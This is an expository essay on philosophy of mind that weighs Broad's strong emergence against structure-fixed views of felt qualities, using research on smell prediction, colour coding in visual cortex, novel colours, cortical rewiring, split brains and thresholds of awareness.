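Broad argued that his archangel, who sees the structure of atoms as easily as people see haystacks, could work out that nitrogen and hydrogen combine in an electric discharge to form a gas that dissolves easily in water. The archangel could also predict the changes in the lining of the nose and in the nerves behind it. But he could not know that a smell of any kind would accompany these changes, or that it would be the smell of ammonia, "unless someone told him so or he had smelled it for himself".

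No experiment explains why there is any smell at all, but scientists can now predict some particular smells and colours quite accurately. Whether this counts against strong emergence depends on what information goes into the predictions. If someone predicted a smell from physics and physiology alone, Broad would be wrong. A prediction that also relied on what people had said about other smells would not refute him, because his archangel could have made it too, given the same reports.

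Ammonia, for example, excites both the olfactory nerve and pain fibres in the trigeminal nerve, which serves the face. A physiologist who had never sniffed ammonia but knew that horseradish excites the same fibres could predict that ammonia would sting, though only because she knew what horseradish is like.

### Smells predicted from molecules

In 2023 Brian Lee and colleagues trained an artificial neural network on about 5,000 molecules whose smells experts had described in words such as "floral" and "beefy". Fifteen trained volunteers then smelled 400 molecules that were not in the training data and rated each on 55 such words. For 53% of the molecules, the network's ratings were closer to the panel's average than the typical panellist's were. A program with no sense of smell therefore described unfamiliar smells about as well as one trained person.

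The network learned about smell only from people's descriptions, so its predictions are fitted to reports. The same is true of *DeepNose* (2024), which starts from a molecule's three-dimensional shape. Its training data often indicate only whether a word such as "sweet" applies, not how strongly. *Graph Neural Networks vs. Traditional QSAR* (2025) adds that labels are hard to standardise because people differ in sensitivity and regions differ in their notions of odour types. If two experts used "musky" for different felt qualities, no network trained on their labels could detect the difference.

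Smell depends so irregularly on chemistry that it might seem to involve brute laws, but most of the irregularity probably arises before the brain is involved. According to *Hierarchies of smell* (2026), adding a single methyl group (one carbon atom with three hydrogens) to a molecule can leave its smell unchanged or abolish it, while molecules with unrelated structures can smell almost identical. A molecule has to fit receptor proteins in the nose, and a small change in shape can stop it fitting.

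A more relevant comparison is between smells and the neural activity that accompanies them. In 2009 James Howard and colleagues scanned volunteers as they smelled minty, woody and citrus odours. Odours of similar quality produced similar patterns of activity in the rear part of the piriform cortex, which receives signals about smell. *Metabolic activity organizes olfactory representations* (2023) used the map of smells from Lee's network to show that molecules close together on the map tend to be closely related in metabolism, meaning that living things turn one into the other in a few steps. The relation between molecules and smells, which looks arbitrary when chemists compare molecular shapes, may therefore be fairly regular when they compare metabolism.

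### Colours and patterns in the visual cortex

Colour is a better subject for precise measurement because hues form a simple order. Red shades into orange, yellow, green, blue and purple, and back to red. Brouwer and Heeger (2009), in *Decoding and Reconstructing Color from Responses in Human Visual Cortex*, tested whether activity in the cortex has the same order by scanning five volunteers who looked at eight hues. The hues were equally light and equally spaced around a circle in a standard colour space designed to make equal distances look like equal differences. While the hues were shown, the volunteers watched for a particular sequence of letters at the centre of the screen. The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in blocks of tissue about three millimetres across.

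Brouwer and Heeger could identify which hue a volunteer was seeing from the pattern of responses across blocks, but not from the average response of an area. They trained a program on all but one of the scanning runs and had it identify the hues in the remaining run. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Area | Correct, average of the five volunteers | Correct, all volunteers' data combined |
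|---|---|---|
| V1 (primary visual cortex) | 56% | 93% |
| V4 (a later area with many colour-selective cells) | 33% | 73% |
| VO1 (next to V4) | 27% | 48% |
| MT+ (specialised for motion) | 20% | 32% |

V1 gave the best results, but the order of its patterns did not match how similar the hues look. When Brouwer and Heeger reduced the patterns in each area to the two dimensions along which they varied most, the eight hues formed a nearly perfect circle in V4 and a similar circle in VO1 with one hue out of place. In V1, neighbouring patterns often belonged to hues that do not look alike. A simulation based on simple differences between cone signals produced a similarly disordered arrangement. The visual system therefore seems to rearrange colour signals between V1 and V4 into an order closer to how colours look.

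A second analysis tested whether the order was good enough to predict a hue left out of the training data. Brouwer and Heeger assumed that each block of tissue contains cells of six kinds, or channels, each of which responds most to a different part of the hue circle. If C holds the six channels' responses to each hue, W the strength of each channel in each block, and B the measured activity, then

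B = WC

The analysis had three steps:

1. Estimate W from the training data, where the researchers know the hues and so can calculate C: W = BCᵀ(CCᵀ)⁻¹.
2. For a new pattern of activity B′, run the model backwards to find the channel responses that would best account for it: C′ = (WᵀW)⁻¹WᵀB′.
3. Compare C′ with the responses calculated for 360 different hues, and choose the closest.

The model identified left-out hues from activity in V4 and VO1 about as accurately as hues it was trained on. With V1 activity, its accuracy fell from 81% for trained hues to 45% for left-out ones. V4's pattern for orange apparently lies between those for red and yellow, so a model trained on red and yellow but not orange can still identify orange.

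This is a real prediction, but it does not come from neurons alone. The six channels divide up a hue circle that psychologists drew from people's judgements, so the model includes reports of how colours look from the start. The standard colour space also reflects other people's judgements, not those of the five volunteers. It is also not settled that V1 holds more information about hue than V4. *Representation of Cone-Opponent Color Space in Macaque Early Visual Cortices* (2022) measured activity in monkeys by an optical method and identified eight hues more accurately from V4 than from V1 in every animal. The scanner's success with human V1 may be partly due to how colour-selective cells are spread out there.

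### Blue as dark as black

The philosopher Paul Churchland tried to go further and predict colours that people had almost certainly never seen. Churchland (2007), in *Chimerical Colors*, a chapter he had first published as an article in 2005, starts from a model of colour vision by Leo Hurvich and Dorothea Jameson. Three kinds of cell compare signals from the long-, medium- and short-wavelength cones (L, M and S) and the brightness of the surroundings (B). Havrilla (2013), in *Complementing Churchland's Novel Strategy*, gives the equations, in which every quantity runs from 0 to 100:

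green–red = 50 + (L − M)/2

blue–yellow = 50 + (L + M)/4 − S/2

black–white = 50 + (L + M + S)/6 − B/2

On each of the three scales, 50 is neutral. Higher values mean red, yellow and white, and lower values mean green, blue and black. The model explains why nothing looks reddish green, since one number can't be both above and below 50. It also implies that no light can produce a blue as dark as black. The black–white value reaches 0 only if L, M and S are all 0 and B is 100, and the other two values are then 50, so the color has no hue.

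Churchland noticed that fatigued cells would break this rule. Suppose someone stares at a yellow patch until her blue–yellow cells respond 30 points lower than usual (an invented figure), and then looks at something black. The three values are then (50, 20, 0) instead of (50, 50, 0). If colour sensations are these triplets of activity, she should see a blue as dark as black. By the same reasoning, other after-images should be as bright as white but strongly coloured, or more vivid than any surface could be. Churchland printed colour plates so that readers could test these predictions.

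He directed this at critics who say that the parallels between colour sensations and cell activity are mere correspondences put together after the fact. It is a good answer to the claim that such parallels can't yield predictions. But the prediction depends on knowing that low values on the second scale correspond to blue, which Hurvich and Jameson learned from people. Someone who believed in a psychophysical law linking triplets to sensations would have predicted the same after-image. Havrilla doubts that the prediction alone closes the gap between brain and experience. He suggests treating it as an intervention in which experimenters change the cells' state in a known way and observe how the experience changes.

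The model is also an idealisation. Physiologists have found cells in the retina and thalamus that compare cone signals, but the colours they respond to most strongly are closer to a pinkish red against blue-green, and violet against yellowish green, than to pure red, green, blue and yellow. After-images are also fleeting, so they are hard to measure precisely.

### A colour outside the normal range

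In normal vision, light that excites M cones also excites L or S cones, because M cones respond to a band of wavelengths that lies between the other two and overlaps both. Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, avoided this by aiming laser light at one cone at a time. They first mapped the type of each cone in a region of 1,000 to 2,000 cones in each subject's retina. An infrared camera then tracked the eye's tiny movements while a laser aimed about 100,000 pulses of light a second at chosen cones. The stimulated region was about a degree wide, four degrees from where the subject was looking.

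In principle, the laser could excite M cones alone and so send the brain a signal it never receives in ordinary life. Fong and colleagues named the resulting colour "olo". Five subjects made 222 colour matches in all. Every subject who compared olo with the purest blue-green light available (501 to 512 nanometres) had to add white to olo before the two matched, so olo lay outside the normal range of colours. Subjects rated its saturation 4 out of 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for the matching pure light.

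In a control condition, the researchers moved each pulse two cones away from its target, and subjects saw the laser's ordinary colour. In another test, subjects could identify the direction of a red line on an olo background, but could only guess when the pulses were displaced. However, the researchers estimated that only a third of the light captured by cones stayed in the intended cell, so subjects saw a diluted version of the colour that pure M-cone stimulation would produce.

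Fong and colleagues knew beforehand that olo should lie outside the normal range and in which direction. By extending the known relation between cones and colours beyond its usual limits, one could guess that olo would be an unusually vivid blue-green. But to find out how it looked, they had to ask people who had seen it. The subjects called it "teal" and "green, a little blue", names for colours they had seen before. This resembles Mary's release, except that the subjects already knew a great deal about neighbouring colours.

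Activity in a single cone does not determine a colour by itself. In *Sensations from a single M-cone depend on the activity of surrounding S-cones*, Schmidt, Sabesan and colleagues (2018) aimed spots of light at individual cones and asked subjects what they saw. Most L and M cones consistently gave a sensation of white, and a smaller group repeatedly gave a hue. Any law linking neurons to colours must therefore apply to comparisons among many cells.

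### Stimulating the cortex directly

Electrical stimulation of the brain can produce experiences without using the senses. Before epilepsy surgery, doctors often implant electrodes in a patient's brain and pass small currents through them to find out what each place does. *Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation* (Fox, Baek and colleagues, 2020) analysed ten years of such sessions, covering 1,537 sites in 67 patients. Stimulation had a noticeable effect at 573 sites, or 37%. Patients reported tingling, smells, flashing lights, fear, and in one case "a blue and silver star". In 116 pretend stimulations with no current, patients reported an effect only 11 times, and one patient accounted for five of these.

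The researchers then assigned each site to one of seven networks, which earlier brain scans had identified by finding regions that tend to be active together. Stimulation had an effect at 55% of sites in the network for touch and movement and 52% in the visual network, but at only 21% in the default network, which combines many kinds of information. The scans also rank the networks from purely sensory to most general, and a network's rank had a correlation of 0.96 with how often stimulation had an effect. That correlation is based on only seven points, but it was still 0.82 when the researchers divided the cortex into 17 networks. Neither the current needed nor the density of nerve fibres explained the pattern.

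The patients' experiences also depended on which network was stimulated. In the visual network, 87% of the effects were visual, and in the network for touch and movement, 89% were bodily sensations or movements. Stimulating other networks produced fewer but more varied effects, including emotions and memories. Parvizi, Quabs and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping*, have since stimulated the insula, a fold of cortex hidden beneath the surface.

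Because the networks came from scans and not from the patients, their order predicts how often people report something. It does not predict the felt qualities of what they report. The order would give someone who had never seen anything no reason to expect flashes rather than tingling from activity in the visual network, and it does not distinguish seeing a blue star from seeing a yellow one.

### What a structural match is evidence for

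For a philosopher who identifies experiences with neural states, the circle of hues in V4 is just what one would expect. If the look of orange is a certain pattern of activity, then orange looks more like red than like green because its pattern is more like red's pattern. An emergentist can propose a simple law with the same result. If v₁ and v₂ are two patterns, and q(v₁) and q(v₂) the looks that accompany them, the law might be

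difference between q(v₁) and q(v₂) = k × difference between v₁ and v₂

where k is a constant. Similar patterns then bring similar looks, and orange falls between red and yellow on this view too.

The evidence is also weaker than it looks because researchers learn how similar two colours look from what people say or which button they press, and neurons produce those responses. If neurons always obey their ordinary laws, some neural activity must explain why people judge orange to be closer to red than to green. A diligent search should find a brain area whose activity matches these judgements, even if the felt qualities were arranged differently or did not exist. V4 and VO1 are good candidates for the location, which is useful to know, but every view that accepts causal closure predicts that such activity exists somewhere in the brain.

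If interactive strong emergence is true, how similar things look might itself influence the judgement. A volunteer could then make consistent judgements that earlier neural activity would not explain. The order in V4 shows no sign of this, but scans this coarse could easily miss a small effect.

Someone who trusts her own awareness of colours, and not just her reports, also has to explain why her experiences of the eight hues form a circle in the order that her judgements imply. If psychophysical laws had paired eight looks with eight patterns at random, there would be 8! = 40,320 possible pairings. Only 16 of these keep every hue beside its proper neighbours (eight starting points, in either direction), so the chance of a match would be 1 in 2,520.

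An emergentist who expected a separate, arbitrary law for every shade should therefore find the match very surprising. But one who thought a smooth law as likely as an arbitrary one would give the match a probability of just over 50%. Its probability under the identity theory is at most 100%, so the match would at most double the odds on identity. The increase is probably smaller, because identity with some neural state does not imply that the similarity will appear in the measurement a researcher chooses. Brouwer and Heeger could also extract a fairly good circle from V1 by choosing other dimensions, but those dimensions accounted for less than 2% of the variation. The more freedom researchers have to choose areas and measures, the less a match supports any theory.

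Horst (2005), in *Modeling, Localization and the Explanation of Phenomenal Properties*, reached a similar conclusion from case studies of vision research. This research explains some facts about what experience is like, such as the impossibility of reddish green, but it doesn't close the gap between neurons and how things feel. The facts it explains are mostly about how qualities relate to one another.

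### Swapped colours

In 1690 John Locke wondered whether a violet might produce in one person the sensation that a marigold produces in another, without either ever finding out. Both would have learned to call violets "violet", and both would sort flowers in the same way. Whether such a swap could stay hidden depends on the shape of the space of colours. It would have to leave all the similarities as they were. If d(x, y) is how different two colours look, and the swap replaces each colour x by f(x), then for every pair

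d(f(x), f(y)) = d(x, y)

A swap like this is a symmetry of the space. Eight equally spaced hues on a perfect circle have 16 symmetries, including the one that leaves every hue in place. The other 15 would be undetectable rearrangements, such as moving every hue one place round or reflecting the circle so that red and green change places.

Human colour space is lopsided. The most vivid yellow is light, whereas the most vivid blue is fairly dark, so someone who saw the two swapped would find the brightest lemons oddly dark. Darkened orange looks brown, which seems to be a different colour, while darkened blue still looks blue. According to Neuroscience News' *Activity Patterns in the Brain Are Specific to the Color You See*, patterns of brain activity also differ more between light and dark versions of warm hues than of cool ones.

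Genji Kawakita and colleagues tested this in 2025 with similarity judgements of 93 colours. A computer program compared the judgements of two groups of people, without labels showing which colours corresponded, and searched for the pairing that best preserved the similarities. When both groups had ordinary colour vision, the program paired red with red and blue with blue. If the similarities had been symmetrical, a wrong pairing would have fitted them equally well. The program could not align the judgements of colour-blind people with those of people with ordinary colour vision.

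Results like this count against a colour inversion that leaves everyone's judgements both unchanged and true, but they do not exclude every inversion. If felt qualities have no effect on neurons, a psychophysical law could in principle scramble them without changing the judgements. A person would then be wrong about her own experience whenever she said that orange looked more like red than like green. Asymmetry also does not exclude an entirely different set of qualities, unimaginable to us, with the same structure. Many defenders of the structure-fixed view reply that such qualities would be the same as ours, because a quality is nothing more than its place in the structure, but this assumes the point originally in dispute.

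Swapped cones may also occur naturally. In the 1990s the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin pointed out that some men, perhaps 14 in 10,000, could inherit genes that put the L pigment in their M cones and the M pigment in their L cones. If the brain treated each cone according to its original type, these men would see ripe tomatoes as other people see limes. But the two types of cone seem to differ in little except their pigment, so the visual system probably learns which is which from their signals. In that case, these men would see normally. Even if their colours were swapped, their brains would process the light from a tomato differently from other people's brains, as both the structure-fixed view and the usual forms of strong emergence require.

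### Qualities that match the world better than the brain

The American philosopher Adam Pautz argues that the relations among qualities often match relations in the outside world better than relations in the brain. Perceived size is one example. V1 contains a map of the visual field, but the centre takes up far more of it than the edges. By a standard estimate, a spot one degree wide covers about 17.3/(E + 0.75) millimetres of V1, where E is its distance in degrees from the point of gaze. The spot covers about 9.9 millimetres at one degree and about 1.6 millimetres at ten degrees. The stretch of active cortex shrinks to about a sixth, yet the spot looks only slightly smaller. Its apparent size therefore matches its real size much more closely than it matches the size of the active area.

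The mismatch between felt proportions and the layout of V1 would refute an identity theory that tied experience to that layout. Identity theorists instead suppose that some other neural property, perhaps the firing of cells in later areas, keeps the right proportions. Such a property very probably exists, since the brain must somehow enable people to judge sizes well. But the theory predicts little until someone specifies the property, and its defenders can respond to each failure by proposing another. Emergentists face the same problem in choosing the neural property for their law. If a law had to mention the perceived object itself, two identical brains in different surroundings could have different experiences, contrary to the structure-fixed view and the usual versions of strong emergence.

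Felt qualities don't always match properties of the outside world. Pautz himself pointed out in 2014 that pain and smell often follow the brain more closely than the stimulus. In experiments by the psychologist S. S. Stevens, the felt strength of an electric shock rose roughly as the current to the power 3.5, so doubling the current made the shock feel about eleven times as strong. Colours also fail to match. *Philosophy and Color* explains that orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow, while there is a red that contains no trace of any other colour. Nothing about the light that surfaces reflect is "pure" or "mixed" in this sense. A theory of felt qualities therefore can't simply derive them from the outside world or from the layout of the cortex.

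### Smooth laws and piecemeal ones

According to Broad, a law is "unique and ultimate" only if it cannot be obtained by putting particular values into a more general law. He also accepted that emergent properties could obey general laws of a limited kind. Chemists knew, for example, that compounds with a certain group of carbon, oxygen and hydrogen atoms are acids. They found such regularities by changing one component while keeping the rest fixed, much as Fong and colleagues changed the balance of activity among the cones.

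By this test, individual shades do not need their own laws, because a rule fitted to other colours predicts reasonably well how orange, a blue as dark as black, or olo looks. Colour as a whole may therefore need only one basic law, or a few. Broad's remarks about the smell of ammonia, however, suggest that even particular qualities need their own laws. The table shows how different patterns should affect the case for brute laws, which are basic psychophysical laws that nothing explains.

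| What experiments might find | Effect on the case for brute laws |
|---|---|
| One rule covers a whole family of qualities and correctly predicts new ones | Lowers it somewhat, because fewer basic laws are enough |
| Each quality needs its own rule, and no rule helps with the next | Raises it, unless researchers are measuring the wrong property of the neurons |
| A rule fitted to some senses correctly predicts the qualities of another | Lowers it a great deal, because one law might cover all experience |
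| Areas with the same structure and activity produce different qualities | Raises it, and counts against the structure-fixed view |

Research on colour fits the first pattern, and smell probably does too when compared with neural activity rather than the shapes of molecules. No one has a rule of the third kind. The results of electrical stimulation are still closer to a list that pairs one network with flashes and another with tingling. If neural structure fixes felt qualities, something about the structure of the visual network should explain why activity there comes with colours rather than smells. Researchers can look for it by studying people and animals whose senses feed into an unusual part of the cortex.

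## Observations of rewired, divided and anaesthetised brains

Patients see flashes when doctors stimulate the visual network and feel tingling when doctors stimulate the network for touch. The visual cortex might produce sights because of its own tissue, such as its cells and layers, or because of its connections to the eyes and to the areas that use visual information. In most brains, the same kind of tissue has the same connections, so it is hard to know which matters. That pairing changes when signals from one sense reach cortex that normally serves another.

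### Visual signals in the auditory cortex

In *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*, Hurley and Noë define cortical dominance as a brain area keeping its old felt quality when its signals come from a new source, and cortical deference as that quality changing to suit the new source. Their main example of dominance is the phantom limb. Some people who have lost an arm feel a touch on the face both on the face and on the missing arm. The face and arm areas are next to each other in the cortex, so signals from the face may have spread into the arm area, which still produces the feeling of an arm.

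That example has become doubtful. In 2025 Hunter Schone and colleagues published scans of three people taken before an arm amputation and for up to five years afterwards. The brain area for the hand had barely changed, and the face had not taken it over. Synaesthesia may be a better case of dominance. Some people see a colour when they hear a word such as "Wednesday", and a brain area that normally responds to colour becomes active.

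In newborn ferrets, Mriganka Sur's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology diverted nerve fibres from the retina to the auditory part of the thalamus, which passes signals on to the auditory cortex. As the ferrets grew, a map of the visual field formed in the auditory cortex, and many cells there came to respond best to lines at a particular angle, as cells in the primary visual cortex do.

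To find out how the animals interpreted these signals, the researchers rewired only one hemisphere. They taught the ferrets to respond in one way to sounds and in another to lights that only the normal hemisphere processed. When the researchers then presented lights to the rewired hemisphere, the ferrets gave the response they had learned for lights. They still did so after the researchers destroyed the visual part of the thalamus on that side. But after the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets missed most of these lights, though they still responded to sounds.

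The rewired ferrets' behaviour is strong evidence that auditory cortex can support visual behaviour, but weaker evidence that the ferrets saw anything. They had only two responses to choose from, so an animal whose sensation was unlike both ordinary sight and ordinary hearing would have had to pick whichever was closer. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, add that the ferrets only had to detect a light. Auditory cortex already detects signals, so it may have detected the visual input in the same way, without using its new angle-selective cells.

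If the ferrets did see, their experience would refute a theory that ties seeing to one location in the brain. It would not refute the structure-fixed view, which ties seeing to neural structure, because the rerouted signals had changed that structure. Connections within the auditory cortex came to resemble those of the visual cortex, although Sur told MIT News that there was "less graceful organization" than in a real visual cortex. An emergentist can say that the psychophysical law applies to the pattern of connections, not to their location. Hurley and Noë likewise accept that deference is compatible with supervenience, because activity in one place can have different neural properties at different times.

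### Touch in the visual cortex of blind people

Blind volunteers provide better evidence about felt quality because they can describe what they feel. Kupers, Fumal and colleagues (2006), in *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex induces somatotopically organized qualia*, taught blind people and blindfolded sighted people to use a device that turns a camera's picture into electrical pulses on the tongue. The researchers also applied magnetic pulses over the visual cortex. Kupers, Pietrini and colleagues (2011), in *The nature of consciousness in the visually deprived brain*, explain that before training the magnetic pulses made the sighted volunteers see flashes, but not the blind ones. After a week of training, the sighted volunteers still saw flashes, but the blind volunteers felt tingling on the tongue, and where they felt it depended on the spot the researchers stimulated.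 A later experiment, reported in *TMS of the occipital cortex induces tactile sensations in the fingers* (2007), produced feelings in the fingers of some blind Braille readers.

Kupers and Pietrini's team regards this as deference. Long nerve fibres could not have grown in a week, so the training must have strengthened connections that already existed. Makin and Krakauer point out that the effects of repeated magnetic pulses spread beyond the stimulated area. If they spread along the strengthened connections to the touch cortex, the tingling might arise there, and the visual cortex would be only a relay that had not taken on any new quality.

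The evidence that blind people need their visual cortex for touch is not conclusive. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* describes an expert Braille reader, blind from early life, who lost the ability after a stroke damaged her visual cortex on both sides. But in blind people this region also helps with language, since magnetic pulses there disrupt tasks involving the meanings of words. In one experiment, pulses over the visual cortex doubled the number of Braille errors and disrupted reading more than pulses over the hand's touch area. Makin and Krakauer find this suspicious, because a region that had merely joined in with touch should not matter more than the touch area. The evidence against is also mixed. The *Abstracts of Scottish Vision Group 2022 Meeting* describe a patient with poor sight who reads both print and Braille, and who did not need the parts of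 visual cortex that responded to Braille to tell the characters apart.

Other blind people have had the opposite experience. Ortiz, Poch and colleagues (2011), in *Recruitment of Occipital Cortex during Sensory Substitution Training Linked to Subjective Experience*, pressed patterns of lines against the palms of 18 blind people and 10 blindfolded sighted people for an hour a day, five days a week, for three months. In the last three weeks, seven of the blind people began to see lights, which became lines at the same angle as the lines on their palms. One said, "I can see it but I do not feel it". Scalp recordings suggested that touch now activated the visual cortex in these seven, but not in the other eleven blind people.

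In the seven people who saw lights, the visual cortex kept its old quality of experience. All seven had once been able to see, and none of the four people blind from birth saw lights, so perhaps an area keeps its quality only if it has had time to acquire one. The sample is too small to establish this. If blindness from birth made no difference, there would still be about an 11% chance (3,432/31,824) that all seven came from the other 14 people. Four of the seven could also still perceive some light.

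Hurley and Noë suggest that the quality of an experience depends on how sensory signals change as a person moves. When the eyes turn, for example, everything in view shifts together. Ortiz's results are hard to explain this way, because the volunteers kept their hands still and nothing they did changed the lines on the palm.

The human results suggest that the quality of an experience depends on the location, wider connections and history of the brain area involved. Activity in the visual cortex is therefore probably not always experienced as visual. But the results would favour brute laws only if tissue with the same structure and activity produced different qualities in different people, and no experiment has come close to showing that. The visual cortex of someone blind from birth differs from a sighted person's in volume, thickness, energy use and connections.

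### One stream of experience or two

Wider connections also seem to matter for the unity of experience. A person who sees a tomato while hearing a bell has one experience that includes both. To stop epileptic seizures from spreading, surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million fibres that joins the two hemispheres.

Each hemisphere receives signals from the opposite half of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, and the left hemisphere usually controls speech. Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga tested split-brain patients in the 1960s. Patients could name a picture shown on the right. When it was shown on the left, they often said they had seen nothing, yet they could pick out the matching object with their left hand. When researchers showed the word "Texas" to the right hemisphere of a patient known as Joe, his left hand drew a cowboy hat, and he could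 not explain why. Sperry concluded that each hemisphere had its own experience.

de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, a review whose twelve authors include people on both sides of the dispute, describe findings that do not fit this neatly. The patients behave normally in company and say that they feel unchanged. Every patient tested so far can report that something appeared, and where, anywhere in the visual field and with either hand or in words. Most cannot say whether a shape on the left matches one on the right, but they can say whether two tilted lines, one on each side, would meet if extended.

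In 2017 Yaïr Pinto and colleagues tested two split-brain patients and found that performance depended on where a picture appeared but hardly at all on whether the patient answered with the left hand, the right hand or speech. They concluded that perception is divided but consciousness is not. In *Visual integration across fixation* (2023), Pinto and colleagues reported that a patient no longer combined the two sides of the visual field automatically, but could still do so deliberately and did not notice the difference.

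Their critics explained the shared control in other ways. Michael Corballis and colleagues pointed to connections beneath the cortex, which surgeons leave intact. Lukas Volz and Gazzaniga proposed cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere makes a tiny movement of the eyes or face and the other detects it. Each hemisphere also has some control over the arm on its own side. A patient's behaviour could therefore be well coordinated even if the hemispheres had separate experiences. One way to test cross-cueing is to vary how much information one hemisphere must pass to the other. A twitch could easily indicate which of four places a flash appeared in, which takes two bits. One picture out of a thousand would be harder to signal, because identifying it takes about ten bits.

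The patients' testimony helps only a little. After the operation, one hand sometimes works against the other, for instance by reaching for clothes the patient does not want to wear. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* notes that patients describe a misbehaving limb, not a second person inside them. But this description comes from the hemisphere that speaks, which would not directly know about an experience confined to the other hemisphere. De Haan and colleagues conclude that the evidence cannot yet settle whether these patients have one stream of experience or two, and that the answer may be somewhere in between.

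Structure-fixed theorists and followers of Broad can both accept that split-brain patients have either one experience or two. The question matters more for theories of which structures give rise to consciousness. Tononi's *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004) implies that cutting the corpus callosum replaces one large conscious system with two smaller ones. If the patients have a single experience, that would count against the theory on either view.

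Interactive strong emergence is the exception, because divided brains could provide evidence for it. If the two hemispheres shared information that no nerve fibre, movement or electrical field could have carried, that would be evidence of a new influence. Libet proposed an experiment on an isolated slab of cortex to look for such an influence. The unity that remains in split-brain patients does not show one, because information can still pass between their hemispheres by many ordinary routes.

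### How much connection is enough

Partial operations show how the brain changes as the number of connecting fibres falls. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander et al., 2025) reports scans of six adults who had undergone callosotomy. In patients with a complete cut, the two hemispheres had largely lost their usual coordinated activity. Coordination was close to normal in a patient whose surgeon had left about one centimetre of fibres at the back of the corpus callosum, which is seven to ten centimetres long.

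Coordinated activity in a resting brain is not the same as unity of experience. De Haan and colleagues mention a patient with all the major connecting bundles cut, whose two hemispheres still had normal coordination in at least two pairs of regions. A sample of six patients, few of them with partial cuts, is also too small to locate a threshold. But if a small fraction of the fibres is enough to maintain integration, then integration does not decline in proportion to the number of fibres cut, and unity might end rather suddenly as a surgeon cuts the last of them.

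Integrated information theory implies that one conscious system becomes two suddenly, when the integrated information of the whole falls below that of a part. The loss of a single fibre could cause this, and the patient's behaviour would hardly change at that moment. Many people find this hard to believe, but a sudden change follows from any theory on which the number of streams of experience is always a whole number, since a whole number cannot change gradually. The alternative is to accept that some brains have no definite number of streams. This seems easier for a structure-fixed theorist, who can compare it to the number of clouds in the sky, than for an emergentist whose basic law must either apply or not apply.

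The number of neurons alone does not determine whether there is experience. The cerebellum contains about four fifths of the brain's neurons, yet people born without one are conscious, as are people who have lost a whole cerebral hemisphere. The cerebellum consists largely of separate modules with little communication between them, while the cortex and thalamus are densely interconnected. The relevant scale therefore seems to be large, interconnected networks of cortex, rather than single cells or the whole brain. Nobody knows how small such a network could be and still support consciousness.

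### Whether awareness comes by degrees

If a new basic feature of nature appears when neurons reach a certain level of organisation, one might expect it to appear suddenly. Claire Sergent and Stanislas Dehaene tested for a sudden change in consciousness in their 2004 paper *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?* They used the attentional blink, a period of about half a second after someone notices one target in a rapid series, when people often miss a second target. Volunteers rated the visibility of the second target, a word, on a 21-point scale. During the blink, most ratings were near one end or the other, meaning that people either saw the word about as well as usual or did not see it at all. When the researchers instead made words harder to see by showing a mask immediately after each one, the ratings changed gradually.

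Later results depend on the task. Sander Nieuwenhuis and Roy de Kleijn (2011) varied the attentional blink experiment and often found gradual changes in awareness. Bert Windey and colleagues (2013) briefly showed coloured digits and found that awareness of colour grew gradually, while awareness of whether the number was larger than five was closer to all-or-none. Morten Overgaard and colleagues have found that volunteers use the middle of the scale more when its points are labelled with descriptions such as "a brief glimpse". Ratings are also reports of experience, and a gradual experience could lead to an all-or-none report if the brain has to store a word in memory before the volunteer can rate it.

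Recordings from the scalp avoid part of this problem. In 2021 Sergent and colleagues played volunteers faint vowels in noise. For roughly the first quarter of a second, the brain's response grew smoothly with loudness. After that, responses to sounds near the threshold fell into two groups, one strong and one weak, even when the volunteers did not have to report anything. This is fairly good evidence for a sudden change in later neural activity, but weaker evidence for a sudden change in experience, because experience might also accompany the earlier, gradual activity.

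### What freezing water shows about thresholds

Ordinary matter also changes suddenly, so even a perfectly sudden onset would not be evidence of a new basic property. At normal pressure, water cooled to 0°C can turn to ice, becoming rigid, expanding by about 9% and giving off 334 joules per gram. This can be explained without a basic law of ice. In 2002 Masakazu Matsumoto, Shinji Saito and Iwao Ohmine simulated 512 water molecules using only the forces between them, and ice formed. A molecule is easier to hold in place when its neighbours are already in place, so once a large enough cluster has formed, the remaining molecules join it.

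Neurons that excite one another can behave in a similar way. A minimal model has one equation:

dx/dt = I + x − x³

Here x is the activity of a network, measured from a middle level, so that negative values mean low activity. I is the input it receives. The term x represents feedback, which pushes activity further in whatever direction it has already gone, and −x³ represents the limits on how far it can go. Suppose the input rises slowly from −1:

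1. At I = 0.38, the activity has crept up to −0.63.
2. At I = 0.39, no steady low level exists any more, and the activity climbs to 1.16.
3. If the input then falls, the activity stays high until I drops below −0.385, where it collapses.

A tiny change in the input causes a large change in the activity, although every term in the equation is smooth. The activity switches back at a different input level, an effect called hysteresis. Similarly, very pure water can stay liquid well below 0°C, but ice melts at 0°C.

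A theorist who holds that structure fixes experience can say that experience begins when a network crosses a threshold. An emergentist can say that the psychophysical law starts to apply at that threshold, or that the law is smooth and experience fades in. Both views are compatible with either a sudden or a gradual onset. Evidence for interactive strong emergence would have to be a jump that the equations for individual cells do not produce, unlike the jump in water, which the equations for its molecules do produce.

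### Losing consciousness under anaesthesia

Anaesthetics let researchers approach the threshold of consciousness slowly. In *Ten Testable Properties of Consciousness*, Tyler (2020), who thinks that consciousness emerges from neural activity, argues that whatever activity underlies consciousness must disappear and return together with it. He counts this among the testable properties but leaves out felt quality because it is not clear how anyone could test it. The timing test can identify neural candidates, but it cannot decide between the views, since on all of them experience stops when the right activity does.

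In 2013 Patrick Purdon and colleagues gave ten volunteers gradually increasing doses of propofol and asked them to press a button in response to clicks and words. The volunteers responded less and less often as the dose rose. At a finer scale, the change can be abrupt. Laura Lewis and colleagues (2012) recorded from electrodes in the brains of three epilepsy patients as they were anaesthetised. Slow waves appeared in the cortex within seconds of a patient's last response. Neurons then fired only during brief parts of each wave, and the timing differed between distant areas, so those areas could rarely have communicated.

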